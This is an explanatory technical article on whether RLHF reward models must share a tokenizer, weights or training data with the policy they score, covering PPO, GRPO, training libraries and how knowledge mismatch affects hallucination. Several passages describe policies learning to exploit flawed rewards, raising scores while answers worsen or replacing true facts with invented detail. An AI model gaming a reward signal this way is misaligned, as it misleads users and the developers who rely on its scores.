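# Must a reward model share its base model and training data with the language model it scores?

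## What is a reward model, and what can it share with the model it scores?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores how good the answer is. Developers use it in the later stages of building a large language model. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large corpus. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers next train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model in that role the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks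 the next action, which here is the next piece of text.

A reward model is made by converting a language model, called its base model. Developers usually pick a base model from the same family as the policy, often a close relative of the policy itself. Some researchers treat this as a habit that saves work, while others think good results require it. Which view is right depends on what the two models would have to share, since they can have some things in common and not others.

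### How a language model becomes a scorer

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into numbered units called tokens, typically words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the token and everything before it. In a model with several billion parameters, this list has a few thousand numbers. The last layer, the unembedding, converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

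To build a reward model, developers take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and swap that last layer for one with a single output. OpenAI's researchers described the swap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The design has changed little since. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour, computes the score as

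$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last real token, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ the weights of the new layer. The prompt and the answer enter the network joined into one sequence, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, so the last hidden state can draw on both. The change is large enough to break software: *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining the internals of reward models, needed its own code because existing tools expect an unembedding and find only a one-row score layer.

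The new layer starts with random weights, so its scores are meaningless before training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, draws these weights from a normal distribution whose spread shrinks as the hidden state gets wider. The layer has only one weight for each number in the hidden state, and sometimes one more. All the other weights, usually billions, come from the checkpoint, so the reward model also starts with whatever the checkpoint encodes about language and the world.

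Projects differ in which checkpoint they turn into a reward model. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the project's own SFT model. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another textbook, loads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a ready-made chat model from Meta. The *CRISP* reward models start from two small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

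### Learning from comparisons

To give the scores meaning, developers train the converted model on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers and a label showing which is better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A language model can also supply the labels. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used, among other data, 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had picked the better answer.

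The usual training method rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength and treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If the reward model gives answer $y_1$ the score $r(x, y_1)$ and answer $y_2$ the score $r(x, y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

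Suppose the two scores are 2.0 and 0.5. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 9.04, gives a probability of about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. If the person did choose the answer with the score of 2.0, the loss for this pair is about 0.20. If the person chose the other one, it is about 1.70. The push on the gap between the scores equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so the pair with the surprising label moves the weights about four and a half times as hard (0.82 against 0.18).

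The formula uses only the difference between two scores. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a 2.0 from another reward model. OpenAI's researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores until the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. A reward model also shouldn't be certain about most pairs, because people disagree. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

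This loss does not include the policy. Training needs prompts, answers and labels, and any network with a single output can in principle minimise the loss. Anything a reward model shares with a policy comes from the reward model's starting checkpoint or the preference data.

### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 to compare 113 reward models. They generated the candidate answers once, with a single policy, and then calculated how well that policy would score on tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills with each reward model choosing the answers.

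The other use changes the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy, in small steps, towards answers with higher scores. In RLHF the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy's starting point gave to the same answer. The second term is the KL penalty, named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions. It penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, to stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues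 used 0.05 in their main runs, and OpenAI used 0.02.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start of training receives a penalty of 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, which is small compared with a score of 2.0. But the penalty adds up over tokens. If each token in a hundred-token answer has become twice as likely, the penalty is about 3.5, which is more than the score.

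PPO works towards this goal token by token. It samples answers from the current policy and estimates for each token an advantage $A_t$, meaning how much better things turned out after that token than expected. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Clipping caps the gain from any one update. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, OpenAI's setting, the policy earns nothing extra for making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as before. In this form of the objective the KL penalty sits inside the advantages, because standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward at every token.

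The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that a PPO run has to hold in memory. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes the answers. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The reward model scores the finished answers. The value model, or critic, predicts the expected reward of an unfinished answer, and the advantage is measured against that prediction.

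Some of these four models can differ more freely than others. The policy and the reference copy match by construction, since the KL penalty compares their probabilities for the same tokens. The reward model contributes only the number $r(x, y)$ to the objective, and mathematically that number can come from any source. But the value model has to give a prediction at each of the policy's tokens, and developers commonly start it from the reward model's weights. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends it by example with a policy of 7 billion parameters. A reward model that splits text into different tokens than the policy does can't be used to start the value model without extra work.

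### Five things a pair can share

The tokenizer is the simplest thing the two models can share. When they use the same one, the policy's token IDs can go directly into the reward model. Otherwise, software has to decode the IDs into text and tokenize it again, and the new tokens will not match the old ones one for one.

A network's architecture includes the kind of layers it has, their number and their width. Two models can share a general design but differ in size. In InstructGPT, an early and influential project, OpenAI built every model on the GPT-3 design with the same token scheme. It trained a single reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion, so two of the three policies learned from a reward model of a different size.

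Two models can share a pretraining corpus, pretrained weights, or both. GPT-3 models of different sizes learned from the same text, but each size has its own weights. Two chat models that were trained from the same pretrained checkpoint share both. A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints behind it, and two models can have the same lineage through pretraining but different checkpoints afterward.

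The reward model's training diverges from the language model's in post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including SFT and reinforcement learning. A paper's summary of its method can simplify how much post-training the two models shared. For example, the main text of the InstructGPT paper describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model. But according to the appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language-understanding datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". The appendix also reports that starting from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model gave similar results.

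Preference data is used to train the reward model and is not part of its base model. It includes prompts and answers. The prompts may or may not resemble those the policy will train on, and the answers may come from the policy itself, a closely related model or unrelated models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest version of its chat model before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. Such a gap between training data and later input is called distribution shift.

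Two real pairs of a policy and a reward model show why it matters to distinguish these five. Both pairs have the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model from the same pretrained checkpoint, and the other from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

| What the pair could share | Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
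|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Same | Different |
| Architecture | Same | Same broad type (a Transformer that predicts the next token), different dimensions |
| Pretraining corpus and weights | Same pretrained checkpoint | Different weights and a different corpus, though both corpora probably contain much of the same public web text |
| Post-training | Different | Different |
| Preference data | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

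The Llama pair shares a base model but differs in lineage after pretraining. Malik and colleagues found that PPO gave worse policies with these reward models than with ones built from Tulu checkpoints, and they treat the pair as mismatched. The Qwen pair has almost nothing in common except training data, which the developer controls. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from both base models on the preference data that the Allen Institute had assembled for Tulu. That data includes answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT and supplied the prompts for their PPO runs. A Qwen-based reward model can therefore have weights unrelated to the policy's and still have learned from the policy's own answers.

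### What "must" can mean

The claim that a reward model must match its policy can mean that the training software will not run with a mismatched pair. The usual obstacle is the tokenizer. Malik and colleagues call it "complicated to implement" a reward model whose tokenizer differs from the policy's, and they left such models out of their PPO experiments. Their remark is about the effort required with current tools. One working program is enough to refute the stronger claim that training cannot work with different tokenizers.

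More often, the claim is that training with a mismatched reward model runs but produces a worse policy than a matched one would have. Malik and colleagues argue this for lineage, and only a comparison of trained policies can test it, with everything else held fixed. Most such comparisons involve models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest commercial systems.

Meta's researchers had a third worry, about whether the scores could be trusted. They started the Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the chat model. They reasoned that an "information mismatch" between the two could otherwise lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are confident false statements. A policy's scores might then rise steadily while its answers became less true, and neither a smooth training run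 nor a high average reward would reveal the problem. Testing this version of the claim requires checking the answers independently of the reward model.

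## Which base models can serve as reward models at all?

Almost any language model can score almost any policy's answers if the software passes them as text, as several widely used training libraries do. But some programs require the two models to have the same tokenizer, and some training methods need more from a reward model than one number per answer.

### Text or token numbers

A reward model can have any vocabulary and architecture if it receives the policy's answer as text. But much PPO code skips the conversion to text and feeds the policy's token IDs straight into the reward model. This keeps the program simple, because the reference and value models need the same IDs anyway. It works only if each ID stands for the same token in the policy and the reward model.

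A short answer in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, can illustrate the problem with using different tokenizers. The text " in the sky." becomes the numbers 304, 279, 12884 and 13, which stand for " in", " the", " sky" and the full stop. A reward model with a different tokenizer could map the same numbers to different text.

| Input to the reward model | Numbers | Tokens the reward model reads |
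|---|---|---|
| The text, encoded with its own tokenizer | 51, 18, 902, 77, 6 | " in", " the", " sk", "y", "." |
| The policy's numbers, unchanged | 304, 279, 12884, 13 | " bank", "ing", " violin", ";" |

The policy wrote " in the sky.", but the reward model read the same token IDs as " banking violin;" and scored that instead. If the reward model's vocabulary had only 10,000 entries, the program would crash at token ID 12884, and the developer would find the mistake at once. With a larger vocabulary, the program keeps running, the reward model returns an ordinary-looking score, and PPO trains on it.

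The same answer always gets the same wrong score, so the policy can learn to produce answers that score higher, and the average reward may climb while the answers get worse. An easy precaution is to send a few good and bad answers through the full training pipeline and compare their scores with those the reward model gives to the plain text.

Passing token numbers directly from one model to another can be unsafe even when their vocabularies largely overlap, because the shared tokens may have different numbers. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained policies from different families side by side and let them learn from one another's answers. Token numbers, special tokens and vocabulary versions differed between families, so the training software decodes each answer and encodes it again for the model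 that receives it. Scalar rewards need no conversion.

### What the training libraries require

The requirements differ between libraries, and even between training methods in the same library. Besides PPO, many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, compares their rewards, and needs no value model.

| Library and method | What the reward model receives | Can the tokenizers differ? |
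|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | The answer, encoded with the reward model's own tokenizer | Yes |
| TRL, PPO | The policy's token numbers | No |
| verl, Reward Loop | A request to a separate reward model server | Yes |
| OpenRLHF, 2025 versions | Token numbers if the program loads the reward model itself, text if the reward model runs on a remote server | Only with a remote server |
| Open Instruct, PPO code of 2024 and 2025 | The policy's token numbers | No |

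When a developer names a reward model, TRL's GRPO trainer loads that model's own tokenizer by default. The trainer's source code, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, doesn't check whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family. A developer can also supply an ordinary function instead of a reward model. The function receives the answers as text and as the policy's token IDs, and it only has to return one number per answer.

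The PPO trainer in the same library is stricter. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page, which now lists the trainer as experimental, documents separate settings for the policy, reward model and value model but only one for the tokenizer. Its example commands use Pythia 1B, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, in every role.

In verl, another open-source library, each reward model runs as its own server. *Reward Loop* (Ding, 2026) describes this design, which is now verl's default way to compute rewards. The servers can share processors with the policy or run on separate ones. On separate processors, the reward model can score each answer as soon as the policy finishes it.

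In OpenRLHF and the Allen Institute's training code, Open Instruct, whether a reward model can score a policy's answers depends heavily on how the two are connected. A reward model that OpenRLHF could not load next to the policy could still score its answers from a remote server. With such a server, Malik and colleagues could have run the PPO pairs they left out.

### Chat templates and padding

A reward model may receive a conversation in a format it wasn't trained on, even if it shares a tokenizer with the language model or the tokens are correctly converted to text. Chat models use a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Each model family has its own template, and two chat models built from the same pretrained model may have different ones.

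If software decodes a conversation with the policy's chat markers still in it and passes the text to a reward model from another family, the reward model's tokenizer usually doesn't recognise the markers. It splits them into brackets, bars and letters, which the reward model treats as part of the message. The software should instead recover the plain messages and apply the reward model's own template. verl's *Config Explanation* describes an option that keeps the original token IDs so that the software can decode them and do this.

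The end of the answer matters most, because the reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last non-padding token. In training, that token was often the marker that closes the assistant's message. If the pipeline leaves the marker out, the score comes from a full stop or the last word, where the scoring layer may never have been trained. The score still looks normal, but it may be much less accurate.

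A blog post about verl, *multiturn tokenization*, warns that templates can also add different tokens depending on the context, so encoding messages one at a time and joining the pieces can give a different result from encoding the whole conversation. The post concerns the policy's training data, but a reward pipeline that assembles conversations from pieces can have the same problem.

Padding causes a related error. Software processes answers in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The reward model uses the padding token's ID number to find the last real token, so if that number is wrong, the score may come from a padding token. TRL's GRPO code therefore copies the number from the reward model's tokenizer into the reward model's settings. If the tokenizer has no padding token, the code uses the end-of-text token instead. The reward model then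 treats a real end-of-text token as padding too and scores the answer one token earlier, which is harmless only if it was trained that way.

A developer can make any of these errors even when the two models share a base model or come from the same family, though a shared tokenizer and template make them less likely.

### Encoders and generative judges

If the reward model receives the answer as text, it doesn't have to be a model that generates text. It can be an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once, in both directions, and produces a representation of it or a label for it. Encoders are often far smaller than chat models. In the introductory PPO example from an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, DistilBERT, a small encoder trained to recognise positive film reviews, scored GPT-2's output. The program joined the prompt and the answer into one string and passed it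 to DistilBERT, so the two models could use different tokenizers.

PairRM is an encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters, built for ranking chat answers. It reads a prompt together with two answers and estimates which answer is better. Snorkel AI used it in 2024 to improve a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The Mistral model wrote five answers to each prompt, PairRM ranked them, and the developers trained the Mistral model to prefer the top answer to the bottom one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model in the training loop, so PairRM could rank the answers before each round of training began.

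The main technical limit of small encoders is input length. DistilBERT can read at most 512 tokens, and PairRM's standard settings cut off each answer at 412 tokens. A mistake near the end of a long answer can therefore be cut off and have no effect on the score. A chat model with a long context avoids this problem, whether or not it is related to the policy.

A generative judge is a language model that receives the question and the answer in a written prompt and replies with an assessment. Developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check. The judge keeps its normal output layer, so its score is part of the text it writes, and software has to extract it. Because the input and output are both text, even a commercial model with secret weights can serve as a judge. One of Ding's examples of a custom reward function sends the answer to OpenAI's API and reads the score from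 the last line of the reply.

This freedom brings its own silent errors. In Ding's example for mathematics problems, the judge writes up to 4,096 tokens, and the program looks for a whole number at the end, recording a score of 0 if it finds none. A correct answer therefore gets 0 whenever the judge adds a sentence after the score, and the training log shows the same 0 for a wrong answer. The example also samples the judge's text with some randomness, so the same answer can get different scores.

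*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with scores from GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a rubric for that question. Alibaba made Qwen and OpenAI made GPT-4o-mini, so the two models share neither a tokenizer nor weights. Neither company has published its pretraining corpus, so we don't know how much pretraining text the models share.

### A value model that starts from the reward model

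Some training designs do tie the reward model and the language model together. The most common is PPO with a value model that starts from the reward model's weights. The reward model is a convenient starting point because it already has a single-output layer. From the first step of training, the new value model predicts roughly the right reward at the end of an answer and gives at least a rough forecast at earlier tokens. A value model built from the policy's checkpoint starts with a random output layer, so its early predictions are meaningless.

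This starting point is practical only if the reward model uses the policy's tokenizer, because one pass through the network then gives a prediction at each of the policy's tokens. With a different tokenizer, software could decode and re-encode each unfinished answer, but a 500-token answer might then need 500 passes instead of one.

A developer who wants to use PPO with a reward model unrelated to the policy can start the value model from the policy's checkpoint instead of from the reward model. OpenRLHF's 2025 versions did this by default when the reward model was on a remote server, but started the value model from the reward model if the program had loaded one. NVIDIA's guide to its own library, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, describes a value model that has the same architecture and tokenizer as the policy and its own training loss, so the reward model doesn't have to match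 the policy.

The value model doesn't need to be the same size as the policy, either. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a value model with 6 billion parameters for every size of policy. It was initialized from the reward model, which was also that size.

GRPO removes the tie altogether. For a group of $K$ answers to the same prompt with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,$$

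which many implementations then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the advantages are 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so nothing has to predict the reward of an unfinished answer. By default, TRL's GRPO trainer also sets the KL penalty to zero and doesn't load a reference model. Of the four models in a standard PPO run, only the policy and the reward model remain.

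Liu and colleagues describe a general shift from value models towards such methods. This shift has weakened one of the main practical reasons for giving a reward model the same tokenizer as the policy.

### Rewards for single tokens

Some methods reward each token separately so that the policy can learn which parts of an answer were good. If the reward model and the policy split text into different tokens, software has to map the reward model's scores onto the policy's tokens. The same problem arises with rewards computed from a language model's token probabilities, as in implicit reward models.

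Liu and colleagues solved a version of it for log-probabilities. They add up the values of all the tokens in a word and divide the total evenly among the other tokenizer's tokens for that word. If word $w$ has the total $Z_w$ and the receiving model cuts it into $C_w$ tokens, each of those tokens gets

$$\tilde{\ell}_t = \frac{Z_w}{C_w}.$$

The same rule could convert token-level rewards between tokenizers. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 to " sk" and 0.1 to "y", and the policy has a single token for " sky". That token gets the sum, 0.4, and nothing is lost. If instead the reward model gives 0.4 to " sky" and the policy splits it into two tokens, each gets 0.2, regardless of how much each contributed.

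The method finds words by looking for spaces. That suits English prose, but Chinese has no spaces between words, so the method can treat a whole clause as one word and give every token in it the same value. Liu and colleagues warn that the alignment is not exact. Rewards for larger units, such as a sentence or a step in a proof, are easier to transfer, because counting characters locates the end of a sentence in either tokenization.

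### Adapters on shared weights

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. One copy of a base model can fill several roles if the software switches adapters between passes. For example, when the policy already has an adapter and the run includes a KL penalty, TRL's GRPO trainer saves a second copy of the adapter for the reference model instead of loading a second full model.

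A developer can build the reward model the same way, with its own adapter and scoring layer on the policy's base model. This saves considerable memory, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an adapter usually takes a small fraction of that. But the reward model must then use the same base model as the policy, because an adapter's weights are corrections to particular frozen weights and don't work on any others. It must also be the same size as the policy, which rules out a larger and possibly better scorer. Developers choose this design to save memory, so its use is not evidence that related models score more accurately.

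### Gradients through the reward model

Ordinary PPO and GRPO use only the score that the reward model returns. Some newer methods also compute how the score would change if the answer changed slightly, and use that gradient to guide what the policy writes. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, EntRGi, for diffusion language models. These models start with blanks and fill in tokens over many steps, in any order, while most chat models write from left to right.

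At each blank position, the policy has a probability $q_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. A reward model reads a token by looking up its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. Embeddings can be mixed, so the method can form a weighted average from the reward model's embeddings $E_k^R$,

$$e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k q_k E_k^R,$$

and ask how the score changes when the probabilities change. The sum requires the two models to share a vocabulary, because token $k$ has to mean the same thing in $q_k$ and in $E_k^R$.

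A blend of many tokens resembles nothing the reward model saw in training, so its score for the blend may be unreliable. EntRGi therefore mixes in the embedding of one real token, $e_{\text{hard}}$, sampled from the policy's probabilities:

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}.$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy is, and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. The method uses the blend when the policy is almost certain, since the blend is then already close to a real token, and relies mostly on the sampled token when the policy is very uncertain. The highest possible entropy in the experiments was about 11, so a position with an entropy of 5.5 got half blend and half sampled token. The gradient always reaches the probabilities through the blend.

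One of the two policies, LLaDA 8B, has a different tokenizer from the reward models. Llama 3.2 1B lacks 45% of the tokens in LLaDA's vocabulary, and Qwen3 0.6B lacks 55%. Tejaswi and colleagues use the reward model's embedding for tokens in both vocabularies and give all other tokens an embedding of zeros and no gradient. If the unmatched tokens have 70% of the probability at some position, the blend contains only the remaining 30%.

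The method still raised the scores. The baseline was best-of-N with four samples, which needs no shared vocabulary. The table gives the average score of the best of four answers on prompts from three benchmarks.

| Reward model for LLaDA 8B | Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Llama 3.2 1B | Best-of-N | 5.34 | 5.92 | 9.05 |
| From Llama 3.2 1B | EntRGi | 6.40 | 6.51 | 9.74 |
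| From Qwen3 0.6B | Best-of-N | 1.77 | 2.29 | 3.90 |
| From Qwen3 0.6B | EntRGi | 2.80 | 3.19 | 4.85 |

The scores in the upper and lower halves come from different reward models, so they can't be compared. Within each half, the same reward model both steered the answers and scored them, so the gains show that the gradients worked but don't establish that the answers improved. Tejaswi and colleagues also used an outside judge for the other policy, Dream 7B, and the gains were small. On RewardBench 2 prompts, at the higher of two sampling temperatures, the judge's average score was 4.25, compared with 4.15 for best-of-N.

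Tejaswi and colleagues also trained both policies on the steered answers. The largest gain in reward over a standard reinforcement learning method was 0.90 for Dream, whose tokenizer matches the reward model's, and 0.52 for LLaDA. The missing gradients may explain part of the difference, but the two policies differ in many other ways, and no run tested the tokenizer's effect separately. They list better handling of mismatched tokenizers as future work.

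### Pairs in published work

RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, describes the usual choice as starting the reward model from the instruction-tuned model of the previous training step. Published projects range from this setup to ones where the reward model and the language model share no parts.

| Project | Policy | Reward model | What the pair shares | What differs or is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
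| InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | GPT-3, 6 billion | Tokenizer, general design, pretraining corpus | Size and weights, for two of the three policies |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 2 chat models | Started from chat model checkpoints | Tokenizer, pretrained weights, some post-training, recent answers from the policy | Output layer, later training |
| TRL's older PPO example | GPT-2 | DistilBERT | No tokenizer or weights | Architecture, size |
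| TRL's current PPO test | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1B | Tokenizer, architecture, pretrained weights | Output layer, later training |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B (2024) | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data | Everything up to the starting checkpoint | Output layer, later training |
| Snorkel AI (2024) | Mistral 7B Instruct | PairRM, 0.4 billion | No tokenizer or weights | Mistral's corpus is unpublished |
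| Malik and colleagues (2025) | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Several, from Tulu and Llama 3.1 checkpoints | Tokenizer, architecture, pretrained weights | Amount of shared post-training |
| Gunjal and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | No tokenizer or weights | Both corpora are unpublished |
| Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) | Dream 7B | From Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 4 billion | Tokenizer | Weights, size, how each model generates text |
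| Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) | LLaDA 8B | From Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B | About half of the vocabulary | Weights, size, how each model generates text |

NVIDIA's policy and reward model are the closest match because both started from the same checkpoint. But NVIDIA didn't build HelpSteer2 from that policy's answers, so two models can start with the same weights and still differ in preference data. Snorkel AI's policy shares no weights with its reward model, PairRM, but PairRM ranked new answers from the policy in every round.

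Most of these projects used a single kind of reward model, so they don't test whether matching helps. In TRL's test, for example, an outside judge preferred the summaries of the PPO-trained policy 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model it started from. This shows the matched pair worked, but Hugging Face didn't test a mismatched pair.

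## Does a reward model need to know what the policy knows?

An early argument for a shared base is the worry of Meta's researchers that a reward model whose knowledge differs from the chat model's might favour hallucinations. In *Llama 2* they gave this as a reason for their design, without an experiment to support it. They also didn't say whether the trouble comes from a reward model that knows less than the policy or from one that knows more, and the consequences are different. (A model "knows" a fact, in the sense used here, if it can tell true statements of the fact from false ones however they are worded.)

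### A scorer that knows less than the policy

Suppose a user asks a policy, "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" The answer is *Solo*. The policy knows this and usually gives the right title, but sometimes it samples an invented one, such as *The Kessel Run*. Suppose also that the reward model comes from a smaller or older base model whose pretraining data didn't mention the film.

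When a reward model is trained on preferences from people who checked the facts and chose the true answers, it can't use facts it doesn't know to predict those choices. Any other feature that helps predict them still lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model learns from what it can detect, such as length, a confident tone, or the presence of names and dates. If the better answers in the data tended to be more detailed, the model scores detailed answers higher.

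The policy then writes two answers. One gives the film's title as *Solo*. The other gives it as *The Kessel Run* and adds a release date and a director. The reward model scores the second answer higher, so PPO makes answers like it more likely, and the average reward rises. The policy had the right title in its weights before PPO, but the training taught it to replace that title with invented detail.

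A reward model that lacks the fact would do less damage if it gave both titles the same score, because training would then push the policy towards neither. The harm arises because it scores them on style instead.

Starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint closes this gap, because both models then have the title in their weights. But any other base model trained on text about the film would close it too. A shared checkpoint also doesn't help with facts the policy lacks. If neither model has learned the title, the reward model can judge the answers only by style, and it again scores the invented one higher.

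### A scorer that knows more than the policy

Now reverse the situation. The policy doesn't know the title and hits on *Solo* in only 5% of its samples, while a reward model from a larger, unrelated base model knows the film well. Suppose it gives a correct answer a score of 2, "I don't know" a score of 0, and a wrong answer a score of −1. If the policy's answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

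$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is above 0 only if $p$ is more than one third. For the Han Solo question, $p$ is 0.05 and the expected score is −0.85, so training favours "I don't know". For a question that the policy gets right 60% of the time, the expected score is 0.8, and training favours an answer.

The reward model had no information about what the policy knew. It only had to distinguish true answers from false ones, and which questions the policy learned to answer depended on its own success rate. With the same reward model, a policy with different knowledge would learn to answer different questions.

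In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker proposes a general version of this scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs some amount $c$. Answering then pays if $p - (1-p)c > 0$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the policy should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With $c = 0$, a wrong answer scores no worse than admitting ignorance, so the policy should always guess. This second scoring rule is common in tests of language models and, according to the talk, causes much of their guessing.

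A reward model can encourage guessing even if it knows every fact. If the people who labelled its preference data disliked "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, it will score the two similarly and the policy will learn to guess. Sharing a base model with the policy would not prevent this, since the error is in the labels.

### Schulman's argument about demonstrations

The Han Solo question comes from a lecture that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023. Schulman claimed that a mismatch in knowledge causes hallucinations. Berkeley News released the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the argument, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg developed it at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

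Schulman compared a pretrained network to a graph of facts. On his account, supervised fine-tuning adds few facts and mainly teaches the model how to answer from the graph. When the model is trained to give the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains it, the model learns to answer from the graph. When it is trained to give the title of the Han Solo film and the graph lacks it, the model learns to guess. Many examples of the second kind teach it to give a plausible answer whenever the graph lacks the fact, even though every answer in the training data was correct. Training it to say "I don't know" when the graph does contain the answer teaches it to withhold facts.

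The people who write the examples can't see what the network knows, so they can't avoid either error. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes examples for a smaller one. He proposed including some examples that express uncertainty, and then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. Goldberg adds that these examples are necessary because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the policy never produces it.

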